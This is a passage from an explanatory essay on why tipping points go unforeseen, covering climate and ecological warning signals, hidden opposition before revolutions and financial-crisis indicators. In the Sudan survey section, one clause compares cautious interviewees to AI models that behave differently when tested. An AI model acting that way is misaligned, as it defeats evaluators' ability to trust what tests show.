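Fast change can also prevent a transition. In another example from Ritchie and colleagues, the valley disappears for a while and then returns. If conditions change slowly, the ball has time to roll away, but if they change fast, the valley returns before the ball has gone far. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (2026) uses the term "safe overshoot" for crossing a tipping point without a transition. An alarm set at the tipping point would sound in both cases, but in the fast case it would be a false alarm.

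In *Koopman Early Warning Signals for Bifurcation and Rate-Induced Tipping*, Nathaniel, Roesch and colleagues (2026) claim to have found a warning signal that does not require the system's equations. Their method learns from data how the system and its input evolve together, and tracks its prediction error, which should grow when the system stops keeping up with the input. They tested it for rate-induced transitions on a fold model with a moving input, a simple oscillator, an Atlantic box model and ten runs of a NASA climate model. In the box model, the variance rose even in runs that did not collapse, while the new indicator rose much faster in those that did. In the NASA model, the circulation moved to a much weaker state in two of the ten runs. The indicator rose markedly in those two from around the year 2150 and stayed comparatively low in the other eight.

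These results are promising, but all the tests on rate-induced transitions used simulations, and the one in a full climate model rests on two cases. The team used the flow of sea ice through the Denmark Strait as the input, which an earlier study of the same ten runs had already linked to the weakening. Someone watching the real ocean would have to choose the input without knowing the outcome. Nathaniel and colleagues also acknowledge that a rise may be hard to interpret without comparison runs that did not tip, and no such runs exist for the real ocean. *Anticipating AMOC transitions via deep learning* (2025) instead uses neural networks trained on many simulated runs in which all three routes to a transition act together. The accuracy of those simulations would limit its forecasts for the real ocean.

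### Systems too slow for the record

Even a transition that passes through a tipping point can be invisible in the data if the system responds slowly. The same number of readings covers fewer recoveries in a slow system, such as the slower populations simulated by van der Bolt and colleagues. If a record covers n recovery times, the standard error of the variance is roughly √(2/n) of its value, which is 10 percent for 200 recovery times and 50 percent for eight. Recovery takes longer near a tipping point, so the same stretch of data covers fewer recovery times, and the variance estimate becomes less precise when a warning is most needed.

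Van der Bolt and colleagues compare a person's balance with the climate. The body corrects its posture about three times a second, so a 30-second recording covers about 90 corrections. For the deep ocean or an ice sheet, a record of several decades may be too short. Much of the evidence for slowing down in the climate comes from the distant past, when conditions changed far more slowly than they do now, so the same signal may not show up in modern records.

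A slow system can also be past its tipping point and still look much as it did before. If the fold model responds a fifth as fast, the passage takes 157 time units instead of about 31. Observers would see only a gentle drift, although the old stable state no longer exists.

### The choice of variable

A real system can move in many directions, not just along a line like the ball between two valleys. The ridge around its valley has a lowest point, like a mountain pass, which researchers call the edge state. As the tipping point nears, the system slows down mainly in the direction of the pass. A variable that measures movement in another direction may not show the slowdown.

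Lohmann, Hansen and colleagues (2024), in *The role of edge states for early-warning of tipping points*, demonstrated this in a system with two variables, x and y. The sum x + y, which pointed almost directly at the pass, showed a clear rise in variance, while the difference x − y showed almost none in the same simulations. The results were similar in a classic two-variable model of the Atlantic circulation. The variance of the circulation's strength, the obvious quantity to watch, doubled before the tipping point. The sum of the temperature and salinity differences between the equator and the pole gave a much stronger and steadier signal, and another combination of the two gave practically none. The paper also cites a study with a full climate model in which the circulation's strength showed no slowing down before a collapse.

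Monitoring the species that is about to collapse may give no warning. *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning* (Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos, 2013) models young prey, adult prey and predators, and only the young prey gave a warning before the predators collapsed. The predators' numbers showed no signal in any of the tests. When the same random shocks hit all three groups at once, as bad weather might, even the young prey gave no warning, and all the autocorrelations fell.

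Sometimes the variable to monitor belongs to a different system. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025) describes cases in which one system's transition triggers another's, and only the upstream system shows warning signs.

In *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026) analyzed variables that capture only part of the critical movement. They treat such a variable as a mixture of one part that approaches a fold and an unrelated part whose variance stays constant. The two variances add up. Suppose an alarm sounds when the total variance is 50 percent above its starting value. If only the critical part is present, its variance has to rise from 1 to 1.5, which happens 56 percent of the way to the tipping point. If the steady part adds a constant 10, the total has to rise from 11 to 16.5, so the critical part has to rise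 from 1 to 6.5, which happens about 98 percent of the way there. An analyst who overlooks the steady part will also think the tipping point is further away than it is.

Systems with several variables can also produce false alarms. Chekroun and Lucarini analyze a two-variable system whose underlying recovery rates never change. As one parameter increases, each disturbance grows for a while before it dies away. The variance rises about a thousandfold and the autocorrelation reaches 0.9997, but the system gets no closer to a tipping point.

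In *Observables for Early-Warning Signals of Tipping Points*, Lohmann proposes first finding the pass in a realistic model, then choosing a variable that points toward it. Lohmann accepts that this gives up the idea of a generic signal, but argues that in practice the indicators have always required detailed knowledge of the system.

| Type of transition | What variance and autocorrelation do | What one would have to measure instead |
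|---|---|---|
| One large shock | Nothing beforehand | How large a shock the system can absorb, and how often such shocks come |
| Constant random shocks | No lasting rise, only a brief one once a large swing has begun | The height of the ridge relative to the shocks, which gives a probability but no date |
| Growing random shocks | Variance rises, autocorrelation does not | The size of the shocks |
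| Narrowing valley | Both fall | The width of the valley and the height of the ridge |
| Fast change | Both may rise, but late, and sometimes also in systems that survive | The speed of the change, how far the system lags behind it, and the future course of the input |
| Slow system passing a tipping point | Both rise, but the record is too short to show it reliably | Recovery over a much longer record, or the processes that control it |
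| Tipping point seen through the wrong variable | Little or nothing until very close | The variable that points toward the pass |

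## Hidden opposition and the surprise of revolutions

Unlike lakes and ocean currents, people change their behavior when they are being watched, especially where they can lose a job or their freedom for the wrong opinion. A government can therefore look secure in every public measure, from membership of the ruling party to attendance at its parades, after most citizens have privately turned against it. Even in a country where everybody spoke freely, though, it could be hard to tell whether a small protest would grow.

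### One person in a crowd of 100

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) studied choices that depend on how many other people have already made them, such as joining a strike or walking out of a dull lecture. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before that person will. At that number, the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the costs. Some costs, such as the risk of arrest, fall as the crowd grows.

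Suppose 100 people are standing in a square, and each will riot once a certain number of others are rioting. Their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, then the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. Now replace the person with threshold 1 with someone whose threshold is 2. The first person still breaks a window, but everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters, so nobody joins in.

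The average threshold is 49.5 in the first crowd and 49.51 in the second, a difference too small for any opinion poll to detect. Granovetter points out that newspapers would still describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker.

More generally, let F(s) be the share of people whose threshold is at most s. If a share s has joined in one round, F(s) will have joined in the next, and the riot stops growing where F(s) = s. Granovetter applied this rule to 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25, and varied only the standard deviation. Up to a standard deviation of about 12.2, the riot stops at six people or fewer, but just above that value, almost everyone joins. This happens because two of the points where F(s) = s merge and vanish, as the two resting points of the fold model do at r = 0.

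This crowd would even show a kind of critical slowing down. When the standard deviation of thresholds is 10, one extra rioter directly draws in about 0.2 others. That figure rises to about 0.7 at a standard deviation of 12 and to 1 at the tipping point, so the effects of a small disturbance take longer to die out as the crowd approaches that point. But this depends on thresholds being spread smoothly. Suppose that everybody in one town of 100 people would join a protest of 60, and everybody in another town of 100 would join a protest of ten. If five students march through either town, nobody joins them, so the march doesn't reveal that the second town is much closer to revolt.

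Who happens to be in a crowd also matters. Suppose a city's population has the evenly spread thresholds of the first example, and each crowd is a random sample of 100 people. In 37 percent of crowds, nobody has threshold 0, so nobody riots. In another 14 percent, exactly one person has threshold 0 and nobody has threshold 1, so that person riots alone. More than half of the crowds therefore produce at most one rioter, while others from the same city may riot on a large scale, even if nobody's opinions change.

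Friendships make riots even harder to predict. Someone with a threshold of 50 percent who sees 48 of 100 people rioting won't join if everyone counts equally. But if this person gives friends twice the weight of strangers, and 15 of their 20 friends are rioting, the weighted count is 63 out of 120, or 52.5 percent, and they join. Friendships can also stop a riot. When Granovetter's team added random friendships to the first crowd, the most common result in most of their simulations was a single rioter instead of 100.

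Real people don't follow their thresholds exactly. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) gave each simulated person a small chance of joining too early, holding back or dropping out, with an average error rate of about 3 percent. Without errors, almost everyone rioted in only a quarter of random crowds of 100 at the critical spread of 12.2. With errors, almost everyone rioted in practically all of these crowds within 25 rounds, and crowds of 1,000 needed only ten. In a large enough crowd, someone joins by mistake when no one else's threshold has been met, and the riot keeps growing.

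The missing person with threshold 1 therefore probably matters little in a nation of millions. But where too few people are willing to go first, a chance cluster of errors can start a cascade that the thresholds alone would not have produced. This resembles a noise-induced transition, in which one can estimate the risk but not the date. Estimating the risk requires knowing the thresholds, and in these models the researchers simply choose them.

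### Why nobody knows the thresholds

Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, distinguishes a person's private preference, which they would reveal in a secret ballot, from the public preference that other people see. Hiding the first behind the second is preference falsification. In Kuran's model, people weigh the rewards and punishments for siding with the government or the opposition against the discomfort of pretending. Supporting either side becomes more rewarding as that side grows, and pretending becomes more unpleasant the further it is from what the person wants. Nobody expects to change the outcome alone, so nobody speaks up for that reason. Each person again has a threshold, and switches sides once they expect the opposition to be large enough. Those who dislike the government most switch first.

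Kuran works through several imaginary societies. In the four below, nobody openly opposes the government at the start.

| Society | Expected opposition needed to start a cascade | Open opposition afterwards | Revolutionary potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No level is enough | 0% | 0 |
| B | 50% | 80% | 0.3 |
| C | 20% | 100% | 0.8 |
| D | 15% | 100% | 0.85 |

The last column is Kuran's measure of how close a society is to a large revolution. It subtracts the opposition needed to start the cascade from the opposition that would result, so for society C it is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Society C could develop out of society B if, for instance, foreign money allowed the opposition to reward its supporters better. In society D, a fifth of the population wants everything the opposition wants, and still nobody admits it, because whoever spoke first would be alone. (These shares are weighted by influence,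 so an officer in the capital counts for more than a farmer in a remote village.)

A forecaster who counts dissidents finds none in any of the four societies. Better spies might not help much, because each person knows only their own views and perhaps those of family and close friends, and nobody has added them up, including the secret police and opposition leaders. Measuring hardship instead of opinion does not solve the problem either. Kuran cites research on France between 1830 and 1960 that found no correlation between collective violence and the degree of mass discontent.

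Iran fits this account well. In September 1977, 16 months before the shah went into exile, a CIA study concluded that his position was very secure. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from abroad, told close associates in spring 1978 that the shah would survive. That December, Khomeini's aides were still looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out in April. A few years earlier, most politically important Iranians had hurried to join the shah's new party, and many said after the revolution that they had resented it.

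The testimony about the party is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Kuran acknowledges, people who served a fallen regime have a strong incentive to claim they did so only out of fear. People tend to understate their opposition before a revolution and exaggerate it afterwards.

Someone watching for worsening conditions could also have missed the trigger in Iran, because an index of political freedom would have shown an improvement. Kuran traces the cascade largely to the shah's easing of repression. The shah gave the press more freedom and allowed open trials for civilians in military courts, apparently to forestall pressure from US President Jimmy Carter.

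Kuran later explained the East European revolutions of 1989 in the same way. The political scientist Daniel Drezner, quoted in One Free Korea's *Daniel Drezner, on the fall of the Berlin Wall* (2014), was in East Berlin that fall and saw no hint that the regime was in trouble. He adds that the Stasi, the East German secret police, estimated that Leipzig had only a few hundred activists. The estimate may well have been accurate even though about 70,000 people marched through the city on October 9, since most of them had probably never been activists. The Stasi had counted the people with the lowest thresholds for protesting, but the government's survival depended on the thresholds of everyone else.

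### Forecasting from the type of country

One way around hidden opinions is to ignore them and ask which kinds of country tend to become unstable. The Political Instability Task Force, a research group funded by the CIA, built a well-known model this way. In *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, Goldstone, Bates and colleagues compared 117 outbreaks of instability between 1955 and 2003, mostly civil wars and collapses of democracy or of state authority, with 351 stable cases from the same regions and years. A model with just four variables separated the two groups better than any more complicated model the team tried. The variables were regime type, infant mortality, whether at least four neighboring countries had armed conflicts, and whether the state discriminated against a minority. Regime type mattered most. The odds of instability were about 37 times as high in partial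 democracies split into uncompromising factions as in full autocracies.

With data from two years before each outbreak, the model correctly classified 80 percent of the outbreaks and 82 percent of the stable cases. The team also ranked almost every country for each year from 1995 to 2004, using only earlier data to set the weight of each indicator. Of the 21 outbreaks in that period, 18 occurred in countries the model had placed in the riskiest fifth.

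These are good results, but one case in four in the first sample led to an outbreak, compared with only 21 of 1,246 cases, or 1.7 percent, in the worldwide test. Of the 251 cases in the riskiest fifth, 233 were false alarms. A warning raised the estimated chance of an outbreak from 1.7 to about 7 percent, which may justify closer attention but which a busy minister could easily dismiss. The test was also not fully independent, because the team had chosen its four indicators using data that included most of the 21 outbreaks. The team later added four outbreaks to its list, and the model had placed three of them in the riskiest fifth.

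The model's accuracy hardly depends on the lead time: it was slightly higher one year ahead and still 75 percent four years ahead. Regime type and infant mortality usually change slowly, so the model mainly identifies fragile countries and cannot predict when a crisis will come. The team estimates that almost half of the countries that enter the riskiest tenth have an outbreak within five years, and nearly 70 percent within ten. Goldstone and colleagues suggest viewing the model as one of resilience, much as Scheffer came to speak of indicators of resilience in lakes.

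The Task Force's definition of instability also leaves out many revolutions, because it excludes transitions to democracy with fewer than 1,000 deaths. Romania's is the only East European revolution of 1989 on its list. Failing to predict the fall of the communist governments in Poland, Hungary, East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria would therefore not count as an error in the model's measured accuracy.

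In *The Future is a Moving Target*, Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019) found that the model performed relatively poorly in more recent years, and that the Arab uprisings alone did not explain the decline. They conclude that the causes of instability change over time, and note similar problems with attempts to predict nonviolent uprisings and armed conflicts. A model's good record in one decade is therefore weak evidence that it will work in the next.

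### The Arab uprisings

On December 17, 2010, the Tunisian street vendor Mohamed Bouazizi set himself on fire. Within a month, protests had ended the 23-year rule of President Ben Ali. Egypt's President Mubarak resigned on February 11, 2011, and unrest reached countries from Morocco to Oman.

Most Arab states had seemed more stable than other developing countries, as the World Bank's Elena Ianchovichina notes in Democracy Digest. The Task Force model gives its lowest risk scores to closed autocracies with low infant mortality, no severe discrimination and few wars nearby. Tunisia was an autocracy with infant mortality well below the world average, and it has only two neighbors, so it could not reach the model's threshold of four neighbors at war. The Failed States Index ranked countries each year using dozens of political, economic, military and social indicators. According to Stenslie (2023),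 in *Intelligence Warning and Revolution*, a reader of the 2010 edition could have expected unrest in Yemen but hardly in any other Arab country.

Stenslie, of the Norwegian Intelligence School, interviewed analysts who had covered the Middle East for Norway's intelligence service before and during the uprisings. Many of the failures they described were unrelated to the choice of indicator. Terrorism and the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq had taken priority over Arab politics. Even the CIA had no analyst dedicated to Tunisia. The Norwegian analysts followed rulers and great-power politics and paid little attention to ordinary people or social media. They had also absorbed a popular theory of why authoritarian regimes last, and spent more effort explaining stability than asking what could end it.

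The interviews took place about 11 years after the events, when everyone knew what the service should have been watching. Hindsight may have distorted what the analysts said about groupthink, but it is less likely to have distorted what they said about priorities. Those priorities matter because an indicator can give warning only if someone is assigned to read it.

Academic specialists had more time to study Tunisia and Egypt, but most of them also missed the uprisings. In a 2011 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, the political scientist F. Gregory Gause III attributed much of the error, including his own, to the assumption that Arab armies would stay loyal because rulers had spent decades securing the support of their officers. The Tunisian and Egyptian armies declined to save their presidents, the Libyan and Yemeni armies split, and in Syria and Bahrain most of the forces stood by the ruler. Gause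 linked these differences to how professional the armies were and whether the soldiers came from the same communities as the protesters.

Preference falsification helps explain why nobody had corrected the assumption that armies would stay loyal. The loyalty a soldier shows in public also depends on what he expects other soldiers to do. In early 1917, as Kuran recounts, both friends and enemies of the tsar considered the Russian army reliable. Three days before the dynasty fell, the British ambassador reported some disorder but nothing serious. Then the regiments in the capital met the crowds and stopped obeying orders. Scholars in 2010 could study how Arab rulers paid and promoted their officers, but they could not observe how soldiers would respond to an order to fire on a large crowd.

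### Can anyone do better?

Critics object that Kuran's theory can explain any outcome after the fact. It can explain a revolution by opposition that people had been hiding, and the absence of one by thresholds that were too high or a spark that never came. As long as nobody can observe the thresholds in advance, no outcome can refute the theory.

The objection is fair when someone applies the theory to a single revolution after the fact. But the theory also makes testable predictions: a ruler's keenest supporters should hold out longest, and a new regime should fear many of the people who marched for it, since some joined only because everyone else did. Kuran finds both patterns in Iran. However, he deliberately studied only surprise revolutions, so his cases cannot show how often hidden opposition exists without a revolution following. Ecologists had the same problem when they chose cases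 because a collapse had happened.

Another criticism is that researchers can ask people what they think. Shamaileh (2019), in *Never out of Now*, argues that grievances in the Arab world were never much of a secret. Everyone knew about the corruption, and surveys had found substantial support for democracy before 2011, which remained stable afterwards. In Shamaileh's view, people did not know whether others would risk protesting, and the Tunisian revolution changed their beliefs about that. This refines Kuran's account more than it refutes it. It suggests that surveys can measure discontent in advance but are much less useful for measuring thresholds.

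A survey in Sudan shows how hard it is to forecast from measured attitudes. The Arab Barometer, a series of opinion polls across the region, surveyed two samples there around the time of the Tunisian and Egyptian revolutions. Shamaileh found that the revolutions made people less critical of their own government. He argues that the news made a successful uprising seem more likely, and that many Sudanese, with a long civil war fresh in their minds, feared the instability that might follow. They may also have become more careful with interviewers, much as AI models can behave differently when tested. In either case, the drop in criticism did not mean that the government was safe for good. The army removed President Omar al-Bashir in April 2019 after months of protests.

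Stenslie recommends mining social media for shifts in mood, which might pick up what interviews miss. But people who fear the police have reason to be careful about what they post. The Sudanese result also suggests that a shift in mood is hard to interpret without knowing what people expect to happen if the government falls.

Kuran believes that such surprises are inevitable but that observers can still identify vulnerable countries. In a 1998 passage that Shamaileh quotes, he wrote that a cascade that toppled one Arab autocracy might encourage hidden dissidents in others and set off a domino effect. This was closer to the truth than most scholarship on the region at the time, but it was conditional and named no country or date, so it would not have helped an embassy in Tunis in December 2010.

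Better data might allow more specific warnings. In 1989 Kuran hoped that researchers would soon be able to track revolutionary potential, and pointed to work at Germany's Allensbach Institute on measuring the gap between private and public opinion. But he also saw that if a respected institute announced that revolutionary potential was high, people would learn that their neighbors agreed with them, and the announcement could start a revolution. Or the government might act on the warning in time to prevent one, and a correct warning would be recorded as a false alarm.

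## Unmeasured links and the failure to foresee financial crises

Forecasters of financial crises have more data than forecasters of revolutions. People under a dictatorship hide their opinions, but banks have to publish accounts, share prices are public, and economists can study more than a century of past crises. The forecasting record is also somewhat better, at least for the slow build-up of debt. But most of the published figures describe banks and countries one at a time, and forecasters had little data on the debts between them, through which losses spread in a crisis.

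### Alarm levels from past crises

*Leading Indicators of Currency Crises* (Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart, 1998) introduced the signals method, which became a standard way to turn economic statistics into warnings. Edison rebuilt the method at the US Federal Reserve and explains each step in *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?* (2000).

The first step is to define a crisis. For each country and month, Edison adds the percentage rise in the price of the dollar (or German mark) to the percentage fall in the country's foreign reserves, weighted so that the two parts vary equally. A crisis is a month in which this index is more than 2.5 standard deviations above its average. The second step is to choose an indicator, such as exports or share prices, and an alarm level, such as the cutoff for the most extreme tenth of the country's own past values. The same rule therefore sets different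 alarm levels in different countries. In one of Edison's examples, reserves had to fall by 9.2 percent to set off a signal in Thailand, 22.2 percent in Korea and 49.5 percent in Mexico. A signal counts as good if a crisis follows within 24 months, and otherwise as false.

Suppose a country has 25 years of monthly data and four crises, spaced far enough apart that their 24-month windows don't overlap. A signal would be good in 96 of the 300 months and false in the other 204. An invented indicator might perform like this at two alarm levels:

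| Alarm level | Good signals | Months before a crisis with no signal | False signals | Quiet months with no signal | Noise-to-signal ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most extreme 10% of months | 20 | 76 | 10 | 194 | 0.24 |
| Most extreme 20% of months | 30 | 66 | 30 | 174 | 0.47 |

The noise-to-signal ratio is the share of quiet months with a false signal divided by the share of pre-crisis months with a good one. In the first row, that is 10/204 divided by 20/96. An indicator that signals at random has a ratio of about 1. The method selects the alarm level with the lowest ratio, which here would be the stricter one, even though the indicator then gives no signal in 76 of the 96 pre-crisis months. Edison tried alarm levels between 10 and 20 percent, and for more than half of the indicators the best ratio was at 10 percent, the strictest level allowed.

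An indicator can have a low noise-to-signal ratio and still miss many crises. In Edison's sample of 28 countries, the real exchange rate, which shows whether a currency is overvalued, had the best ratio of 21 indicators but ranked 15th by the share of crises it signaled at least once beforehand. It signaled month after month before some crises but gave no signal before many others. Falling exports had a worse ratio but gave at least one signal before 72 percent of crises.

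The Asian crisis of 1997 was a proper test because Edison could set the alarm levels using only data up to April 1995. In Thailand, six indicators were signaling in May and June 1997, and the currency collapsed in July. Signals had also accumulated in Korea, Malaysia and the Philippines, but Indonesia had few. When Edison combined the indicators into a single probability of crisis for December 1996, Pakistan, South Africa, Brazil and Colombia ranked highest, and Korea and Indonesia were much lower. The model frequently missed crises or predicted ones that never came, and Edison recommends it only as an aid to ordinary country monitoring. Kaminsky (2000) is more optimistic. After examining 102 crises in 20 countries, she concluded that the Asian crises were of a familiar kind and that an economy's fragility is a useful indicator of future crises.

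Even the list of past crises depends on when someone draws it up. Edison's index showed five crises in Malaysia with data up to April 1995, but only one, in 1997, with data up to 1999. The 1997 crisis was so severe that it raised the index's average and standard deviation, and the earlier five no longer stood out. A warning once counted as correct could therefore be counted as a false alarm years later.

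The International Monetary Fund (IMF) began tracking several such models in 1999. *Assessing Early Warning Systems* (Berg, Borensztein and Pattillo, 2005) found that one model with a long horizon had done well compared with guesswork, credit ratings and private analysts' risk scores. The results for a second were unclear, and two short-horizon models from private firms had generally done poorly.

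### More than sixty possible causes of 2008

An early warning system has to predict which countries will suffer and when. In *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the 2008 Crisis*, Rose and Spiegel (2009) tried only to explain which countries had suffered, after the fact. They tested more than sixty possible causes across 107 countries, using data from 2006 or earlier on factors such as bank regulation, credit, house and share prices, foreign debt, government budgets and the quality of institutions. If none of these could explain which countries had suffered, there would be little hope of predicting which would suffer in the next crisis and when.

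Nobody can observe the severity of a crisis directly, so they treated it as a hidden variable with two equations:

severity = γ × cause + error

outcome = β × severity + error

They used four outcomes from 2008 and early 2009: each country's economic growth and the changes in its stock market, exchange rate and credit rating. They estimated both equations together, adding the causes one at a time and controlling for population and income each time. They then repeated the analysis in four other versions.

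Almost none of the more than sixty candidate indicators predicted which countries would suffer most. Countries where house prices had soared between 2003 and 2006 did not suffer significantly more, and the quality of regulation made no clear difference. Countries with large trade and income deficits, or with small reserves relative to their short-term debt, fared worse in some versions of the analysis but not in others. The only robust predictor was a rise in the value of the stock market relative to the economy between 2003 and 2006. At the usual 5 percent significance level, about three of the candidates would pass a single round of tests by chance.

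Part of the problem may lie in how they measured severity. A simpler ranking they built from the same four outcomes places the United States, where the crisis began, 27th. Australia is 13th, largely because its currency fell, although its economy grew by 2.1 percent in 2008. But leaving the exchange rate out of the severity measure did not make the other causes much more successful.

Rose and Spiegel had also left out contagion, the spread of a crisis from one country to another. A country with a balanced budget and modest debts can still be in trouble if its banks have lent to foreign banks that fail, or have borrowed from foreign lenders who suddenly demand repayment. No domestic statistic would show that danger. Rose and Spiegel acknowledge that this omission could explain their poor results, but point out that this explanation would not help forecasters. Even if the shock came from abroad,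 the countries' own characteristics did not show which could withstand it.

In a companion paper on 85 countries, Rose and Spiegel (2009) added links to the United States. A country that owned American securities would lose money when their value fell, and one that exported to America would lose customers. Yet heavily exposed countries did no worse than others, and perhaps slightly better. This is evidence against the simplest contagion explanation, in which damage is proportional to direct exposure, but losses may still have arrived by indirect routes. In an update, *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the Crisis* (2011), they still found few reliable indicators, though richer countries and those with looser credit regulation seemed to have had worse crises.

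### Loans that lenders can refuse to renew

One indirect route is short-term funding. Rose and Spiegel cite the economist Stephen Cecchetti's observation that banks relied on short-term loans from one another, which let them expand and shrink quickly in normal times. When lenders stopped renewing these loans, the banks ran out of cash. The mechanism is the same as in a run by depositors, except that other financial firms withdraw the money and no visible queue forms.

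A hypothetical bank has 10 in cash and 90 in mortgages and bonds. It owes 35 in long-term debt and 60 to lenders who decide each morning whether to renew, which leaves 5 of its own capital. One morning, these lenders ask for 20 back. The bank pays out its cash and has to raise another 10 by selling assets. If buyers pay 90 percent of the assets' value, it sells 11.1 worth, loses 1.1 and survives. If other banks are selling too and buyers pay only 60 percent, it has to sell 16.7 worth, loses 6.7 and is bankrupt.

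Every lender therefore has reason to leave if enough others are leaving, much as each rioter in Granovetter's crowd joins if enough others have joined. The bank's capital was 5 percent of its assets all along. If the 60 had been due in ten years, that ratio would have been the same, but the bank would have survived.

Rose and Spiegel had no direct measure of how quickly lenders could withdraw their money. Their closest indicator was probably the ratio of bank lending to deposits, since a bank that lends more than it holds in deposits must raise the rest elsewhere. Countries with a high ratio fared significantly worse in four of the five versions of the test. The link disappeared in the fifth, which compared countries within the same region and income group, so the link may reflect some other feature of the regions that suffered most.

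Countries can face the same problem as banks. According to research by Marcel Fratzscher, cited by Rose and Spiegel, currencies fell against the dollar in 2008 by an average of 23 percent in countries with below-average reserves and 7 percent in the others. Fratzscher suspected that American investors who needed dollars were refusing to renew their loans abroad.

### The same loss in two networks

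Exposures between institutions were the other missing measurement. Suppose four banks, A, B, C and D, each have 10 in capital. A owes B 30, B owes C 30 and C owes D 30. Together they have lent 24 to an investment fund, which goes bust and repays nothing. Each bank pays its depositors before it pays other banks. A bank that fails loses another 8 because it has to sell its assets in a hurry.

If each bank lent the fund 6, each loses 6 of its 10 in capital, and all four survive. If A made the whole loan, it loses 24. Its capital covers 10 of that, and the remaining 14 plus the 8 from the hurried sale fall on B. B's loss of 22 exceeds its capital by 12, and another 8 for the sale brings C's loss to 20. By the same arithmetic, D loses 18.

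| Bank | Loss if each bank lent the fund 6 | Loss if A lent the fund 24 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6, survives | 24, fails |
| B | 6, survives | 22, fails |
| C | 6, survives | 20, fails |
| D | 6, survives | 18, fails |

The banks' total capital, their total lending and the fund's default are the same in both cases, so an indicator based on total lending or average capital would have the same value in both. Measuring direct exposure to the fund would not be enough either, because in the second case D has lent nothing to the fund, or even to A, and would look safe. If losses in 2008 spread along chains like this, it is less surprising that direct exposure to the United States predicted so little.

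Spreading a loan across many banks does not always make them safer. If a fund defaulted on a debt of 44 owed equally to four banks, each would lose 11, and all four would fail if each had less than 11 in capital. If the fund had instead borrowed the full amount from just one of those banks, and that bank owed nothing to the others, only that bank would fail. Judging which arrangement is more dangerous requires knowing everything the banks and the fund owe one another, as well as the likely size of the shock. Regulators now attempt part of this analysis when they stress-test banks.

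### How calm markets encourage borrowing

Even a bank that measures its own risk carefully can be misled if the measure depends on recent prices. Suppose an investment firm has 12 in capital, which must be enough to cover a price fall three times the usual monthly swing. When prices typically move 2 percent a month, the capital must cover a 6 percent fall, so the firm can hold assets worth 200. After a few quiet years, the usual swing is 1 percent. The capital now has to cover only a 3 percent fall, so the firm can hold 400, 388 of it borrowed.

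The firm has followed the same rule throughout, and the market looks half as risky as before. But a 4 percent fall in prices, which would once have cost the firm 8, now costs it 16 and wipes it out. Even if prices do not fall, the firm would have to sell half of its assets if monthly swings returned to 2 percent. When many firms use similar rules, their sales push prices down and make the swings larger, which forces further sales. Falling variance misled observers in the same way when a narrowing valley brought the ridge closer.

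Something similar happened in American housing, where typical mortgages rose from 70 or 80 percent of a home's appraised value to 90 or even 100 percent, according to Martin Feldstein, whom Rose and Spiegel cite. A house with an 80 percent mortgage can lose a fifth of its value before it is worth less than the loan, while one with a 95 percent mortgage can lose only a twentieth. While prices are rising, both kinds of loan look safe, because a borrower who cannot pay can sell the house.

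Bordo (2017) recounts that the economist Hyman Minsky in the 1970s and officials at the Bank for International Settlements in the early 2000s feared that asset booms built on credit would end in a serious crisis. The officials thought that a long period of low interest rates would feed such a boom. They described a fragile system but did not say when a crisis would come. Calm alone is also a poor warning sign, since markets are sometimes calm because little is wrong.

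*Lack of Critical Slowing Down*, the study that distinguished growing shocks from a single large one, found that prices became more variable before major stock market crashes, but it found no critical slowing down. This pattern fits a market hit by growing shocks better than one approaching a tipping point. The rise in variability may still be useful, but by the time it appears, firms that borrowed heavily while markets were calm may have few buyers for the assets they need to sell.

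### Credit booms raise the risk for years

Debt builds up slowly, which makes it easier to measure than a run on a bank. In *Credit Booms Gone Bust* (2012), Schularick and Taylor collected data on 14 countries from 1870 to 2008 and found that credit growth strongly predicts financial crises. Their estimates imply that each additional percentage point of credit relative to GDP raises the probability of a banking crisis by about 0.3 percentage points.

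The danger is much greater when asset prices are rising as well. Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues (2022), in *Predictable Financial Crises*, estimated that after three years of rapid growth in both credit and asset prices, a country has about a 40 percent chance of entering a financial crisis within the next three years, compared with about 7 percent in normal times. They argue that this refutes the view that crises come without warning. Their data cover 42 countries from 1950 to 2016 (Advisor Perspectives, *Financial Crises Are Predictable*, 2022). The danger zone for business lending begins when three-year credit growth is in the top fifth of the whole sample and stock returns over the same period are in the top third.

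A nearly sixfold increase in risk is a strong result that a finance minister should take seriously, but about six in ten such booms are not followed by a crisis within three years. Richter, Schularick and Wachtel point out that some booms are a healthy response to better economic prospects. The cutoffs also come from the complete record, including the years after 2008, so a regulator in 2005 could not have calculated them. Even 140 years of data provide limited evidence, since *Financial Crises, Credit Booms, and External Imbalances* (Jordà, Schularick and Taylor, 2011) counts only five episodes of global financial instability in that time.

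These results can be reconciled with Rose and Spiegel's failure. Rose and Spiegel's credit variables mostly measure the amount of credit relative to GDP in 2006, so a rich country with a large, stable banking system would score high without having had a boom. Their one robust predictor was a three-year rise in an asset market, which is one of the two conditions for Greenwood and colleagues' danger zone. The two studies also had different aims. Greenwood and colleagues estimate when a country is more at risk than usual, while Rose and Spiegel tried to explain why a single worldwide crisis hurt some countries more than others.

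### What central banks could have known before 2008

In *An evaluation of early warning models for systemic banking crises*, Beutel, List and von Schweinitz (2018) tested whether such indicators would have worked in real time. Their study for the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, covers 22 banking crises in 15 advanced economies between 1970 and 2016. They tried to predict whether a crisis would begin 5 to 12 quarters later, which would leave at least a year to act.

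One of their ten indicators is the credit gap, the difference between a country's ratio of credit to GDP and its long-run trend. International banking rules use the same measure to guide how much extra capital banks should hold during a boom. A logit model combines the indicators into a probability:

p = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

z = −2.77 + 0.53 × credit gap + 0.43 × house price gap + 0.50 × investment gap − 0.63 × current account balance + smaller terms

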